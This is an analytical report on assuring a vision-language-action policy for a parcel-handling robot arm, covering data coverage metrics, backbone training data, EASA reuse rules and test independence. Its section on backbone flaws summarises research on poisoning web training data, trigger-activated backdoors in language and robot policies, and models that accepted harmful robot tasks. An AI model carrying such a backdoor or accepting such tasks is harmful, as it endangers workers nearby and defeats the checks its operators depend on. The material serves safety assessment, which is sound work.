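The firm could save 10,000 images from a week of operation and report the share that lies within distance r of a training image. It could also look at the ten most distant images, which might show a new type of packaging or a dirty lens.

No value of r has a natural meaning, and the network that produces the embedding determines what counts as similar. The MLEAP Consortium distinguishes changes at the level of pixels, domains, objects, scenes and scenarios, and an embedding may be sensitive to some levels but not others. A network trained to name objects may give a torn bag and an intact one almost the same embedding, although the torn one is more likely to fall. Projecting the embeddings onto a two-dimensional plot discards more information, and an empty area of the plot could represent a condition that never occurs or one that nobody recorded.

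A distribution discriminator estimates how likely it is that data comes from the intended distribution. Its advantage is that an assessor can test it. EASA takes the idea from its 2020 report with Daedalean. The firm might require its discriminator to accept at least 95 of 100 new sets of depot images and reject at least 95 of 100 unsuitable sets. EASA leaves these details to the applicant because they depend on the use and the statistical confidence it needs.

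The result then depends mostly on which unsuitable sets the firm chooses. If it uses kitchen scenes from the pool, D can tell them from depot scenes by camera angle alone, so it would pass even if it were not sensitive to parcels at all. Depot images with no soft bags, or with morning light only, would be a much harder test. If the discriminator rejects those images, that is evidence that the firm's data doesn't have those two gaps, but it isn't evidence about gaps that nobody thought to simulate.

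### Neuron coverage and surprise

Some researchers have tried to recover the idea of code coverage by looking inside the network. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general formula for neuron coverage. The tester divides a network f into a set U of units, runs the test set D, and averages a score φ over the units:

coverage(f, D) = Σ φ(f(unit, D)) / |U|

The oldest version, from 2017, treats each neuron as a unit and sets φ to 1 if any test input raises the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. If 900 of 1,000 neurons pass the threshold, coverage is 90%. Later versions treat groups of neurons as units, within a layer or across several. One of these adds up how strongly the neurons in each layer vary together.

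Ren and colleagues tested seven such criteria on transformer language models, the type of network at the core of most VLA policies, to see whether coverage rises when a test set contains inputs that make the model fail. These inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. The researchers conclude that most of the coverage gain comes from the inputs being new, whether or not they cause errors. Using coverage to guide the search for new failures helped only slightly, with a gain reported as 4.56% in the paper's abstract and 3.35% in its introduction.

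The criteria did better as measures of variety. Coverage followed the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and it followed the spread across categories in 30. However, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) questions how researchers establish that one test set is more diverse than another. It also points out that a varied set of mainly rare cases could score low because it leaves ordinary cases untested. Ren and colleagues found that at least one criterion depends on the order of the inputs, so an assessor could get a different score by shuffling the same tests.

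Surprise adequacy compares the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training data. For a classifier, one version divides the distance to the nearest training example of the same class by the distance from that example to the nearest one of another class. A high ratio means the input is far from the training examples of its class. A tester can then divide the range of ratios into bands and count how many contain at least one test input.

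A robot policy outputs movements, which don't come in classes, so the tester would have to define some (such as "closing the gripper") or estimate how common each pattern of network activity is. Surprise is also a poor measure of danger. A new poster on the depot wall could produce a high score without affecting the arm, while a small box full of metal would produce a low score until the arm tried to lift it.

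### Instructions

For a VLA policy, coverage also has to include the instructions people give it. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applied pairwise testing to instructions in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen with ten standard tasks. Filling templates from the standard instructions, such as "put A on B", with objects from the scene gave 234 candidate instructions. Ninety were enough to cover every pairing of action, object and destination. Three of those were standard tasks, and removing them left 87.

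They then ran four policies that their developers had fine-tuned for this benchmark. All four succeeded at all ten standard tasks. A language model had classified 24 of the 87 new instructions as feasible, but none of the policies completed any of them. In 43 of its 87 episodes, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead of the instructed one. In 13 episodes, it also created hazards that the instructions had not called for, such as a tipped wine bottle or a stove left on.

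Rewording the instructions was less damaging. Darwish and colleagues wrote 13 paraphrases of each standard task, 130 instructions in all. Success rates ranged from 48% for OpenVLA to 92% for π0.5, one of the newer policies.

These results are a warning for the parcel firm, whose policy also learned its final task from a short list of instructions. The policies had seen the verbs and many of the objects but not the pairs, so a count of words would have shown good coverage. Measuring coverage by pairs has a different problem. Most pairs make little sense, and a firm could raise its score by testing them. The language model labelled 62 of the 87 instructions infeasible, and human reviewers, who hadn't seen the labels, disagreed with 13 of the model's 87 labels. A firm would do better to list the instructions it will allow, add the mistakes that staff are likely to make, and decide beforehand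 what the arm should do in response to each.

No finite list covers everything people might say, so Darwish and colleagues added a monitor that compares where the policy's attention goes with a successful run and stops the robot if the two differ for three seconds. It stopped 87% to 100% of failing episodes, depending on the policy, and 3% to 5% of successful ones. The median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second episode, which would often be too late to prevent a parcel from falling.

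### How many independent examples?

All these scores count episodes, and some count frames. EASA's description of representative data requires independent sampling as well as the right distribution, but robot demonstrations are rarely independent. Each episode contains near-identical frames, and episodes from one scene share the table, the light and often the operator.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If a data set of n episodes has m episodes in each scene, and ρ is the correlation between episodes from the same scene, the effective sample size is

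n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, episodes from one scene are no more alike than any others, and when ρ is 1, they are all the same for the purpose in question. If 5,000 demonstrations are split evenly across 100 scenes and ρ is 0.5, each scene has 50 episodes and the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 5,000 demonstrations then provide about as much information as 196 independent ones.

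The difference is large enough to change an assessor's conclusions. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test allows a gap between the data and the ODD of 1.9 percentage points with 5,000 independent examples, but 9.7 points with 196. If the episodes were test runs without a failure, 5,000 independent runs would show that the failure rate is below 0.06%, while 196 would show only that it is below 1.5%.

Recording more demonstrations in the same scenes adds little. With ρ at 0.5, even a million demonstrations from those 100 scenes would be equivalent to fewer than 200 independent ones. Spreading the original 5,000 over 200 scenes would make them equivalent to about 385. The estimate therefore depends on counting scenes correctly. If ρ were 0.5 in DROID and its 76,000 successful episodes were spread evenly across scenes, they would be equivalent to about 4,000 independent episodes using the original 2,080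 scene IDs, but only about 1,100 using the corrected count of 564.

A data set has no single effective size, because ρ depends on what the firm wants to measure. A fixed lamp gives every episode in a scene the same light, so ρ for lighting is close to 1 and 100 scenes count as about 100 examples. ρ may be much lower for the gripper's path, which varies with each parcel and operator. The firm can estimate ρ from its own recordings if it knows which scene each came from.

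### States the robot brings about

The policy's movements produce most of the images and joint positions that come after the starting scene, so a list of starting scenes doesn't determine what the robot will encounter. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that replacing one policy with another at the same success rate can change how the robot moves and which parts of its workspace it uses. The differences between policies were small among successful runs, since the task largely determines the movement. Even so, a firm that measures coverage of robot states with one checkpoint should measure it again with the next.

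Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *VLATest*, made an early attempt at a coverage metric for VLA policies. Their program generates simulated scenes by varying ten things: the type, position and orientation of the target objects, the same three properties and the number of distracting objects, the brightness of the light, and the position and angle of the camera. They found no existing coverage metric suited to robot manipulation and thought neuron coverage could be too expensive for such large models. They therefore borrowed "trajectory coverage" from research on self-driving cars:

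TC = positions visited / positions that can be reached

Despite the metric's name, Wang and colleagues used it to measure how much of the desk the target object's starting positions covered. Ten scenes covered about 10% of positions, 100 scenes covered 62% to 66%, and 1,000 scenes covered 100%, which they took as a sign that their tests were sufficient. But random placement on a desk divided into about 100 squares would produce almost exactly the same figures. A thousand random placements would almost certainly reach every square, and a finer grid would have given a lower score.

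The same team's other experiments show that the full score for position coverage was a poor guide to how well the policies worked. In 1,000 scenes per task, all with default lighting and camera positions, the seven policies succeeded on average in about 12% of attempts to pick up an object and fewer than 1% of attempts to put one object into another. When the researchers repeated the successful runs with different lighting, only 61% still succeeded. When they instead moved the camera by up to 5 cm and turned it by up to 5 degrees, 34% did. Position coverage was already complete and did not reflect either weakness. The policies date from 2022 to 2024, so their success rates are out of date, but the problem with the metric remains. Wang and colleagues call the metric a pragmatic choice that may not be the best.

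Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, use the metric with a variant, trajectory coverage under failure, which counts only the positions where the robot failed. This shows whether a test has found many separate weaknesses or the same one repeatedly. Their main contribution is a way of choosing the next test. After some initial runs, a simple model learns to predict the probability p that a scene will cause a failure. The program then picks the candidate with the highest score:

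score = αp + (1 − α)d

Here d is the distance to the nearest scene already tested, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weight α grows as testing proceeds, up to 0.85, so the search gradually shifts from favouring variety to favouring likely failures.

On four policies, this method found more failures than random testing or testing for variety alone. GR00T-N1.6's success rate fell from 64.4% to 34.7% because the tests were harder. The lower figure can't be used to estimate how often the robot will fail in service, but it is a good reason to distrust a high average success rate.

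It also suggests that variety only partly indicates where failures occur. Trajectory coverage under failure doesn't solve this problem, because a tester can calculate it only after finding the failures. Kanwal et al. and Darwish et al. worked entirely in simulation, so neither showed that a higher coverage score predicts fewer failures on a physical robot.

### A list of things that can change

Before measuring coverage, the firm needs to know which parameters belong in its ODD. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers a systematic list. It starts from a task the robot can do, such as "put carrot on plate", and classifies any change by what it affects. A change is visual if the first image looks different, semantic if the instruction is different, and behavioural if a skilled operator would have to move differently. A change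 can be any combination of these, which makes seven categories. Within them the paper identifies 22 axes, such as camera viewpoint, rephrased instructions and the shape of the object.

Changes that are behavioural but neither visual nor semantic, such as changes in an object's mass, fragility or surface friction, are especially relevant to parcels. A box looks the same whether it weighs one kilogram or ten, so camera data with no heavy parcels can still score perfectly on coverage measures based on embeddings, discriminators or neuron coverage. The gap would show only if mass were specified as a parameter and measured with a scale.

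Gao and colleagues used the taxonomy to design a test for a physical robot in the BridgeData V2 kitchen set-up. The test has four basic tasks and 55 variations on them, covering 13 of the 22 axes. Three policies attempted every condition five times, for 885 trials. They performed poorly on most axes, and especially poorly on semantic changes, even though they contain language models.

The researchers also calculated how well a policy's result on one axis predicts its result on another. The average correlation was 0.84 between axes within the visual category, −0.07 between axes within the semantic category, and 0.02 between axes in different categories. These figures are rough because so few policies were tested, but they give the firm no reason to assume that an arm that works under new lighting will also follow new wording, or that an arm that can follow synonyms can also follow an instruction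 that refers to "the larger box".

More training data didn't fill the worst gaps either. OpenVLA's average success on changes that were both visual and behavioural was 22% when trained on Bridge data alone and 48% when trained on the larger multi-robot pool. But performance did not improve significantly on the three axes where the Bridge-only version had struggled most, which included camera viewpoint.

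The taxonomy is limited as a way to measure coverage. The test varies one axis at a time, so it covers none of the 78 possible pairs of its 13 axes. Five successes in five trials are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Gao and colleagues defend the seven categories as complete, but say that they drew the 22 axes from existing research and that others may add more.

### Which scores can support a claim?

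A coverage score can support a claim in a safety case if the firm fixed the list of items to cover in advance and a full score rules out a specific defect. Pairwise coverage meets this test, since a full score means no listed pair is missing. Neuron coverage doesn't, because nobody can name a defect that is ruled out once every neuron has been active.

| Metric | Claim that a good score can support | Main use otherwise |
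|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, pairwise and three-way coverage | The data contains every listed combination | Finding habits in how staff recorded |
| Distribution discriminator | The data lacks the particular gaps used to test the discriminator | Flagging data from elsewhere |
| Effective sample size | An estimate from the data has a stated precision | Deciding whether to record in new scenes |
| Embedding distance, neuron coverage, surprise | None by itself | Choosing inputs for a person to examine |
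| Trajectory coverage | The tests included every listed position | Showing whether failures are spread out or clustered |

None of these metrics supports a claim that the arm works. For that, the firm needs success rates from independent trials, broken down by pairs of conditions. But the metrics do let the firm correct one claim in its data argument. It claimed that its 2,000 local demonstrations cover every combination of conditions in the ODD, which was false. It could instead claim that they contain every pair of listed conditions. This could well be true, and the firm can check it in an afternoon if it recorded the conditions of each episode. It would then have to explain why pairs are enough, and add demonstrations and tests for any three-way combination that its engineers consider dangerous.

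## What can be shown about a vision-language model pretrained on web data?

The parcel firm can count pairs of conditions in its own demonstrations, but not in the web images and text used to pretrain its policy's backbone, because it doesn't have them. They are the largest part of the policy's training data, and the firm knows less about them than about any other part.

### What developers disclose

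A backbone is usually built from older models. OpenVLA's backbone, Prismatic-7B, combines the language model Llama 2 with two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2. Anyone can download the roughly one million examples used to train these parts to work together, but not the data used to train each part originally. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta used two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from publicly available sources and none from its own products, but it doesn't list the sources. Google trained SigLIP on images from WebLI, a private collection of about ten billion, and Meta hasn't released the 142 million images used to train DINOv2.

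Other well-known policies have similar gaps:

| Policy | Backbone | What outsiders can learn about the backbone's data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | The final million examples are public, but most of the earlier data is not |
| π0 and π0.5 | PaliGemma | Google names the image datasets, but they include WebLI |
| GR00T N1 | Eagle-2 | NVIDIA describes its image-and-text data, but the image encoder learned from WebLI |
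| Gemini Robotics | Gemini 2.0 | Google gives only general categories |

At least three of these four backbones depend on WebLI. If the parcel firm ran OpenVLA and π0 side by side, their agreement would not be independent confirmation, because a flaw in WebLI could cause the same error in both.

### What the backbone adds and how fine-tuning changes it

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, tested how much web data helps a robot policy handle unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. A policy with 5 billion parameters succeeded 9% of the time when trained from random weights and 42% when fine-tuned on robot data from a pretrained backbone. Co-training, which mixes web data into the fine-tuning, gave 44%. It helped more with a 55-billion-parameter backbone, raising success from 52% to 63%. The researchers suggest that continued training on web data helps the model retain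 what it learned earlier.

Freezing is a more direct way to preserve that knowledge. The developer leaves some weights unchanged and trains the rest. Kim and colleagues compared several versions of this when they adapted OpenVLA to a new robot arm, with 33 trials of each:

| What training could change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 69.7% |
| Small matrices added to the network (LoRA) | 68.2% |
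| Everything except the image encoders | 47.0% |
| The language model's last layer and its token embeddings | 30.3% |

With so few trials, the difference between the first two results isn't meaningful, but freezing the image encoders probably did hurt performance. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, also found frozen backbones inadequate, since ordinary web data doesn't teach a model to control a robot. However, they found that a newly added action head can damage an unfrozen backbone during training and make the policy worse at following instructions. They therefore block the training signal from the action head to the backbone, and train the backbone separately on web data and a simpler representation of the actions. Freezing can still work in some designs. NVIDIA kept the backbone of GR00T N1.5 frozen and reported that the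 policy followed instructions better than its predecessor, although other parts of the design had also changed.

This creates a conflict between performance and evidence. The supplier's test results still apply to the backbone if it stays frozen, but not if all its weights change.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) appears to offer a compromise. It keeps an original weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

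W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, and B and A have a shared inner dimension of 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The firm can store the supplier's file unchanged and record its own small addition separately, which makes version control easier. But the robot uses W′, which includes the addition, and even a small addition can change the response to any input. The supplier's results may therefore no longer hold, even though the firm can use the unchanged file to prove which backbone it started with.

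### Two routes through EASA's guidance

Under objective RU-01, EASA expects applicants to assess a trained model before any reuse. The assessment covers the model's behaviour, performance, domain, documentation and licence, as well as the level of assurance required. The next step depends on whether the applicant trains the model further.

| Evidence | Off-the-shelf model used as supplied | Model fine-tuned by the applicant |
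|---|---|---|
| Functional analysis (RU-02) and deactivation of unused functions (RU-03) | Required | Required for the original model |
| Data requirements and data management | Required for the test set | Required for training, validation and test sets, with a possible exemption for feature engineering |
| Evidence about the training process | The supplier's documentation can meet many objectives | All the objectives apply |
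| Tests of the trained model | Required, with exceptions if the supplier includes a version verified on a target platform | Required |
| Version control | Covers the model and its documentation | Also covers the original model and its documentation |

Under the off-the-shelf route, the training objectives still apply to the applicant if the supplier's records don't show that they were met. The applicant would then need evidence about a training run it did not observe.

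The parcel arm falls under the second route. Oddly, adding 2,000 demonstrations that the firm can document well means it can no longer rely on the supplier's records for much of the training evidence. This difference is justified because fine-tuning creates a new model that the supplier hasn't tested, but the web data is equally hard to inspect with or without fine-tuning.

EASA seems to have had a simpler kind of fine-tuning in mind. It describes networks whose early layers learn general features such as edges and colours, while the final layers learn the new task. Developers generally freeze the early layers. Kim and colleagues got the worst result in their experiment when they trained only near the output, so a firm that did the same with OpenVLA could end up with a much less capable robot arm.

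The guidance also refers to one original model, but the parcel arm has several. The firm started from a VLA policy, which was built on a backbone, which was built from a language model and image encoders. EASA doesn't explain how far back the functional analysis should go. It would make sense to go back at least to the backbone, because web data can teach a model to read text and recognise faces, and robot demonstrations may never test those abilities.

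### Which functions can a firm switch off?

RU-03 is the hardest of the three reuse objectives for a VLA policy to meet, because the weights contain no separate module to switch off. The firm can still remove some outputs. OpenVLA represents actions with 256 tokens taken from its language model's vocabulary, so the firm could block every other token to prevent the policy from producing sentences. In a policy with a separate action head, the developer may be able to delete the layer that produces words.

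Removing one of a model's outputs leaves in place the abilities that influence the others. Suppose a parcel has "LEFT" printed on its side and the instruction is to put it in the right bin. If the backbone learned to read from web images, the printed word might affect how the arm moves. The firm has no use for this ability, but it can't delete the weights responsible without risking the policy's ability to recognize parcels. It can test parcels with misleading words, cover large text or read the destination from a barcode with conventional software. These measures reduce the risk but don't meet RU-03 as written.

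The functional analysis has a similar weakness. An engineer can compare a conventional component's list of functions with the requirements. A backbone's supplier can list the benchmarks it used, but nobody has a complete list of what the model learned. The firm could show that the policy performs the required functions and list the unused abilities it has tested, but it couldn't show that it had found all of them.

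### What the proposed Issue 03 adds

EASA's Issue 02 left generative AI for later. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a second-hand account of the opening chapters of the proposed Issue 03, reports that the proposal covers large language models and allows off-the-shelf models under "strict criticality limits" and with careful evaluation of their performance. The essay doesn't give the limits. EASA's own announcement of the proposal mentions reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, but not off-the-shelf models.

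The limits will matter more to a robot maker than the change in scope. Issue 02 already allows supervised learning only up to Level C, and a tighter limit for off-the-shelf models could leave only Level D, where a failure has minor effects. By analogy, a VLA policy could choose which parcel to pick up next but couldn't be the only thing preventing the arm from hitting someone.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a "net safety benefit" in the proposal, which could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction wouldn't be available for the most catastrophic failures. A depot could make a similar case if its arm reduced lifting injuries, but it would have no equivalent board to judge the claim. The idea also isn't settled, because Issue 03 is still a proposal. The formal rules may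 take longer to cover generative models. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the agency had left that extension for later.

### Do flaws in the backbone reach the robot?

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, tested a simulated arm whose policy used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. They gave it blocks with photographs of faces and instructions such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box". A photograph cannot show that someone is a criminal, so the arm should not have chosen any block, but it did, and it picked Black men as criminals about 10% more often than white men.

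A model used for planning can accept harmful tasks. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked language models to judge possible robot tasks, and some models accepted tasks such as taking away a person's mobility aid.

These experiments show that a bias can pass from a general model into a robot's choices, but they don't show how often this happens in a VLA policy after fine-tuning. The parcel arm isn't instructed to judge people, but people work within its reach. If its image encoder recognises some skin tones or kinds of glove less reliably than others, the arm may respond differently to different workers' hands, which the firm can test directly.

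Poisoning is the deliberate insertion of harmful training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that someone could have altered 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for about $60. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents could give a language model a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The number stayed roughly the same for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones trained on far more clean data. The backdoor in the main experiment was fairly harmless, since it only made the models produce nonsense.

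Robot policies can have backdoors too. In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) built backdoors into VLA policies. The backdoors worked in nearly every trial with the trigger, barely affected performance without it, and survived further fine-tuning. This is a concern for a firm that downloads a policy from an unofficial source, but the researchers tampered with the policy's training themselves. None of these three studies traced poisoned web data through a backbone and robot training to a physical failure. That path is plausible, but these studies don't show how likely it is.

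### Must the training data be open to audit?

A developer could reasonably argue that strong tests make an audit of the training images unnecessary. A falling parcel causes the same injury whatever data trained the backbone, and the firm can observe the arm's behaviour but can't predict it by inspecting ten billion images. EASA's off-the-shelf route is partly consistent with this argument, since it applies EASA's data requirements only to the test set. In its September paper, EASA also says that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs.

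The comparison with tools works only if the output is checked before anyone relies on it. Conventional software can check that a proposed movement stays within speed and position limits, but it can't easily confirm that the gripper will hold a torn bag for the next two seconds. The arm therefore acts on output that has been only partly checked, and the firm has to infer from earlier trials that the rest will be safe.

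Such trials are weak evidence about rare triggers. If a trigger appears in a fraction q of ordinary picks, the probability of meeting it at least once in N independent picks is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If a trigger appears in one pick per million, a test of the 30,000 picks needed to support the firm's drop limit has only about a 3% chance of including it. If the trigger remained that rare in service, it would add little to the average risk. But an attacker could present it on purpose, and a change of packaging could suddenly make an accidental trigger common. In either case, the test would no longer represent the conditions of use.

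Access to the data wouldn't solve this problem by itself. If 250 of a billion training documents were poisoned, an auditor who read 100,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of finding one. Automated filters can search every document, but somebody has to know what to look for. Open data is more useful for answering a specific question, such as whether the backbone's training set included a website later found to be compromised or a test image that was supposed to be new.

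The case for relying mainly on tests is stronger for the parcel arm, provided that something independent of the policy limits the harm it can do. A conventional controller that restricts speed and reach still works if the policy has a backdoor. The firm should also verify that it has the supplier's genuine weights, which costs almost nothing compared with an audit. If the policy itself had to prevent injuries, test results from the depot would not be enough, because neither the trials nor the available records could rule out rare unsafe behaviour.

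### What would improve the evidence

Open-data backbones would let outsiders investigate a suspected flaw and train a comparison model without the suspect data. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) released a family of vision-language models with new image-and-text data. One version combines OLMo, a language model with public training data, with OpenAI's CLIP image encoder, whose training data is private. The paper reports similar performance with MetaCLIP, an encoder with a more open data process. A developer who wants an auditable backbone therefore has to check that every component is open, but may be able to replace a closed one with little loss of performance.

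European law now requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that this applies to open-source models too. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, although models released before the obligations began have a transition period. The parcel firm could learn from a summary which large collections a developer used, but it couldn't use the summary to inspect a particular image or measure how well the data represents gloved hands.

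Small backbones may escape the requirement altogether. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10²³ arithmetic operations in training as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 inside OpenVLA, this gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

which is just under the threshold.

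Providers must also inform companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits, which is close to what EASA's reuse objectives require. But Arab 48 notes that some open-source models can be exempt from documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. The firm could therefore receive a public summary of the training data but not the technical information it needs for its functional analysis.

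A contract with the supplier could fill some of that gap. The firm could ask for hashes of the backbone and policy, a list of data sources and filters, results on hands and printed text, known failures, and notice of any change to the weights. It could also ask for an independent assessor to inspect confidential records on its behalf. A firm that downloads free weights usually has no supplier obliged to answer these requests, so it may have less evidence than a firm with a contract.

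## Can test data be kept independent of the training data?

The less the parcel firm can find out about its backbone's training data, the more its safety case depends on test results. Under objective DM-06, the applicant sets aside a test set and uses it first on the trained model and later on the inference model. For safety-related applications, EASA wants stricter independence, so this set should share no data points with the training and validation sets. The test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate.

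A robot developer can follow the rule about data points without making the test data independent of the training data. Suppose the developer shuffled the individual frames of its 2,000 episodes and put a tenth of them in the test set. No frame would be in two sets, but nearly every test frame would have a neighbour in the training set, recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later. Splitting the data by whole episodes would solve that problem, but the same objects could still appear in both training and testing. If the developer used 400 parcels five times each and split the episodes at random into sets of 1,600, 200 and 200, more than 99% of the test episodes would show a parcel that also appears in training.

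### Why so much rests on the test set

Objective LM-04 asks for a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model can perform in operation than it did in development. EASA prints one based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. With n training examples and a probability δ that the bound fails, it is

gap < √( (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

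When d equals n and both are large, the bound is √(ln 2), or about 0.83. A policy that made no errors in training could then fail 83% of the time without violating the bound. Reducing the gap to 0.05 would take about 3,500 independent examples for every unit of d. If d were only equal to the number of weights in OpenVLA, that would require 25 trillion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

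The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model that training could have produced. A test concerns a single policy, which nobody changes once the trials begin, so the size of the network doesn't matter. EASA therefore points applicants to bounds from the testing phase, with the drawback that they need a large test set. If p is the true success rate and p̂ is the rate in n independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives

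P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If we set the right-hand side to 5%, we need 738 trials to estimate the success rate to within 5 percentage points, and 18,445 to estimate it to within 1 point. The firm's 200 test episodes give an estimate only to within 9.6 points. Many published robot tests are no larger. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports simulated success rates based on 200 episodes each. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark for physical robots, runs each policy once in each of 50 test scenes that resemble the training data, which gives a margin of 19 points.

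Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to rare failures. It would require about 184 million picks to measure the arm's drop rate to within 0.01 percentage points, whereas 30,000 picks without a drop are enough to support the limit of one in 10,000. Both calculations assume that the trials are independent of each other and of the training data. If the firm spread 738 trials over ten sites, and trials at the same site had a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 89 independent trials, and the margin would be 14 percentage points instead of 5.

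### Kinds of overlap

| What training and test share | How it can inflate the result | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring frames | The policy has trained on an almost identical image | Divide the data by recording session |
| Objects | The policy may have learned to grip this box and few others | Reserve some parcels for the test |
| Rooms | The policy may rely on the background or the height of the belt | Reserve a site |
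| Operators | Staff may place test parcels where they placed them for the demonstrations | Let a program choose the positions |
| Web images | The backbone may have learned from pictures of the same packaging | Use packaging that is newer than the backbone |
| A public benchmark | Developers keep whichever changes raise the score | Write a new test |

Some overlap between test and training data is legitimate. The parcel arm will always work at the same conveyor, so the firm can fairly test it there, even though the local demonstrations come from that conveyor. The parcels it handles in service will be new, so the test parcels have to be new too. To claim that the arm would also work at a second depot, the firm would need to test it at a depot that supplied no training data.

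Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, run both kinds of test on physical robots. In one track, they fine-tune each policy on 100 demonstrations per task, collected at the test site with the same robot. The other track allows no fine-tuning for the task and compares policies in pairs, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. Policy rankings differed substantially between the tracks on all three robots that appeared in both. A firm that plans to fine-tune therefore can't rely on a policy's results in unfamiliar rooms to predict how it will do after local training. Nguyen and colleagues also publish their demonstrations, so future policies may have already trained on data from the test sites before they are tested there.

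### What a LIBERO score measures

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO, the simulated benchmark from which Darwish and colleagues took their kitchen tasks, has the same test tasks as training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. A score on LIBERO can therefore be accurate and still reveal little. When they changed the objects, positions, instructions and surroundings, policies that had scored above 90% fell to 0% under some of the changes. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a policy still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. π0.5 did somewhat better, scoring 38% on one group of tasks after the objects moved, compared with 0% for OpenVLA and π0.

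Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for four of the policies under three of the changes:

| Policy | Original test | Camera moved | Robot's starting pose changed | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% |
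| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT's 81.5% score may not be evidence that it understands language. On one of the four groups of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero.

It is less clear that these policies had overfitted to the test. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) object in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that both studies used conditions outside the training data, so the falls may only show that the policies generalise badly. To separate the two explanations, they varied conditions only within the range of the training data. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the official test always puts the blocks in the same positions. With new positions drawn from the training range, the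 average number of tasks that a policy called X-VLA completed in a row, out of five, fell from 4.17 to 3.14, which does look like overfitting. On LIBERO, they generated new starting positions with the benchmark's own program and ran each of three policies 10,000 times. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point.

A LIBERO score therefore reliably measures success in familiar scenes. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to those scenes, and running the policy another 10,000 times wouldn't extend the result to others. The same limit applies when a laboratory repeats a physical test at the table where it recorded its demonstrations.

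A program can pass such a test largely by copying. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, trained no policy. Their program finds the demonstrated moments most similar to the present one and blends the actions that followed them. It succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO trials using 1,693 demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues achieved success rates between 92.4% and 100% on the four main groups of tasks with a small network that can't read instructions and receives only a code for each task. They chose the best of several versions by benchmark score, which probably raised the reported results a little. They also counted 79 papers with LIBERO results from March 2026 alone, so many developers have had a chance to tune their methods to the benchmark.

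Harder versions only partly solve the problem. On 420 of the modified LIBERO-Plus tasks, the lookup program succeeded 82.4% of the time and beat seven of nine VLA policies. Scores have also risen, and the best policies no longer collapse as policies did in 2025. π0.5 reached 85.5% on the same 420 tasks, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a newer policy on LIBERO-Plus. Some of this improvement is probably real, but LIBERO-Plus has been public for a year and developers can now tune to it as well. Researchers keep writing replacements, and *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) cites two from this year, LIBERO-X and LIBERO-Para.

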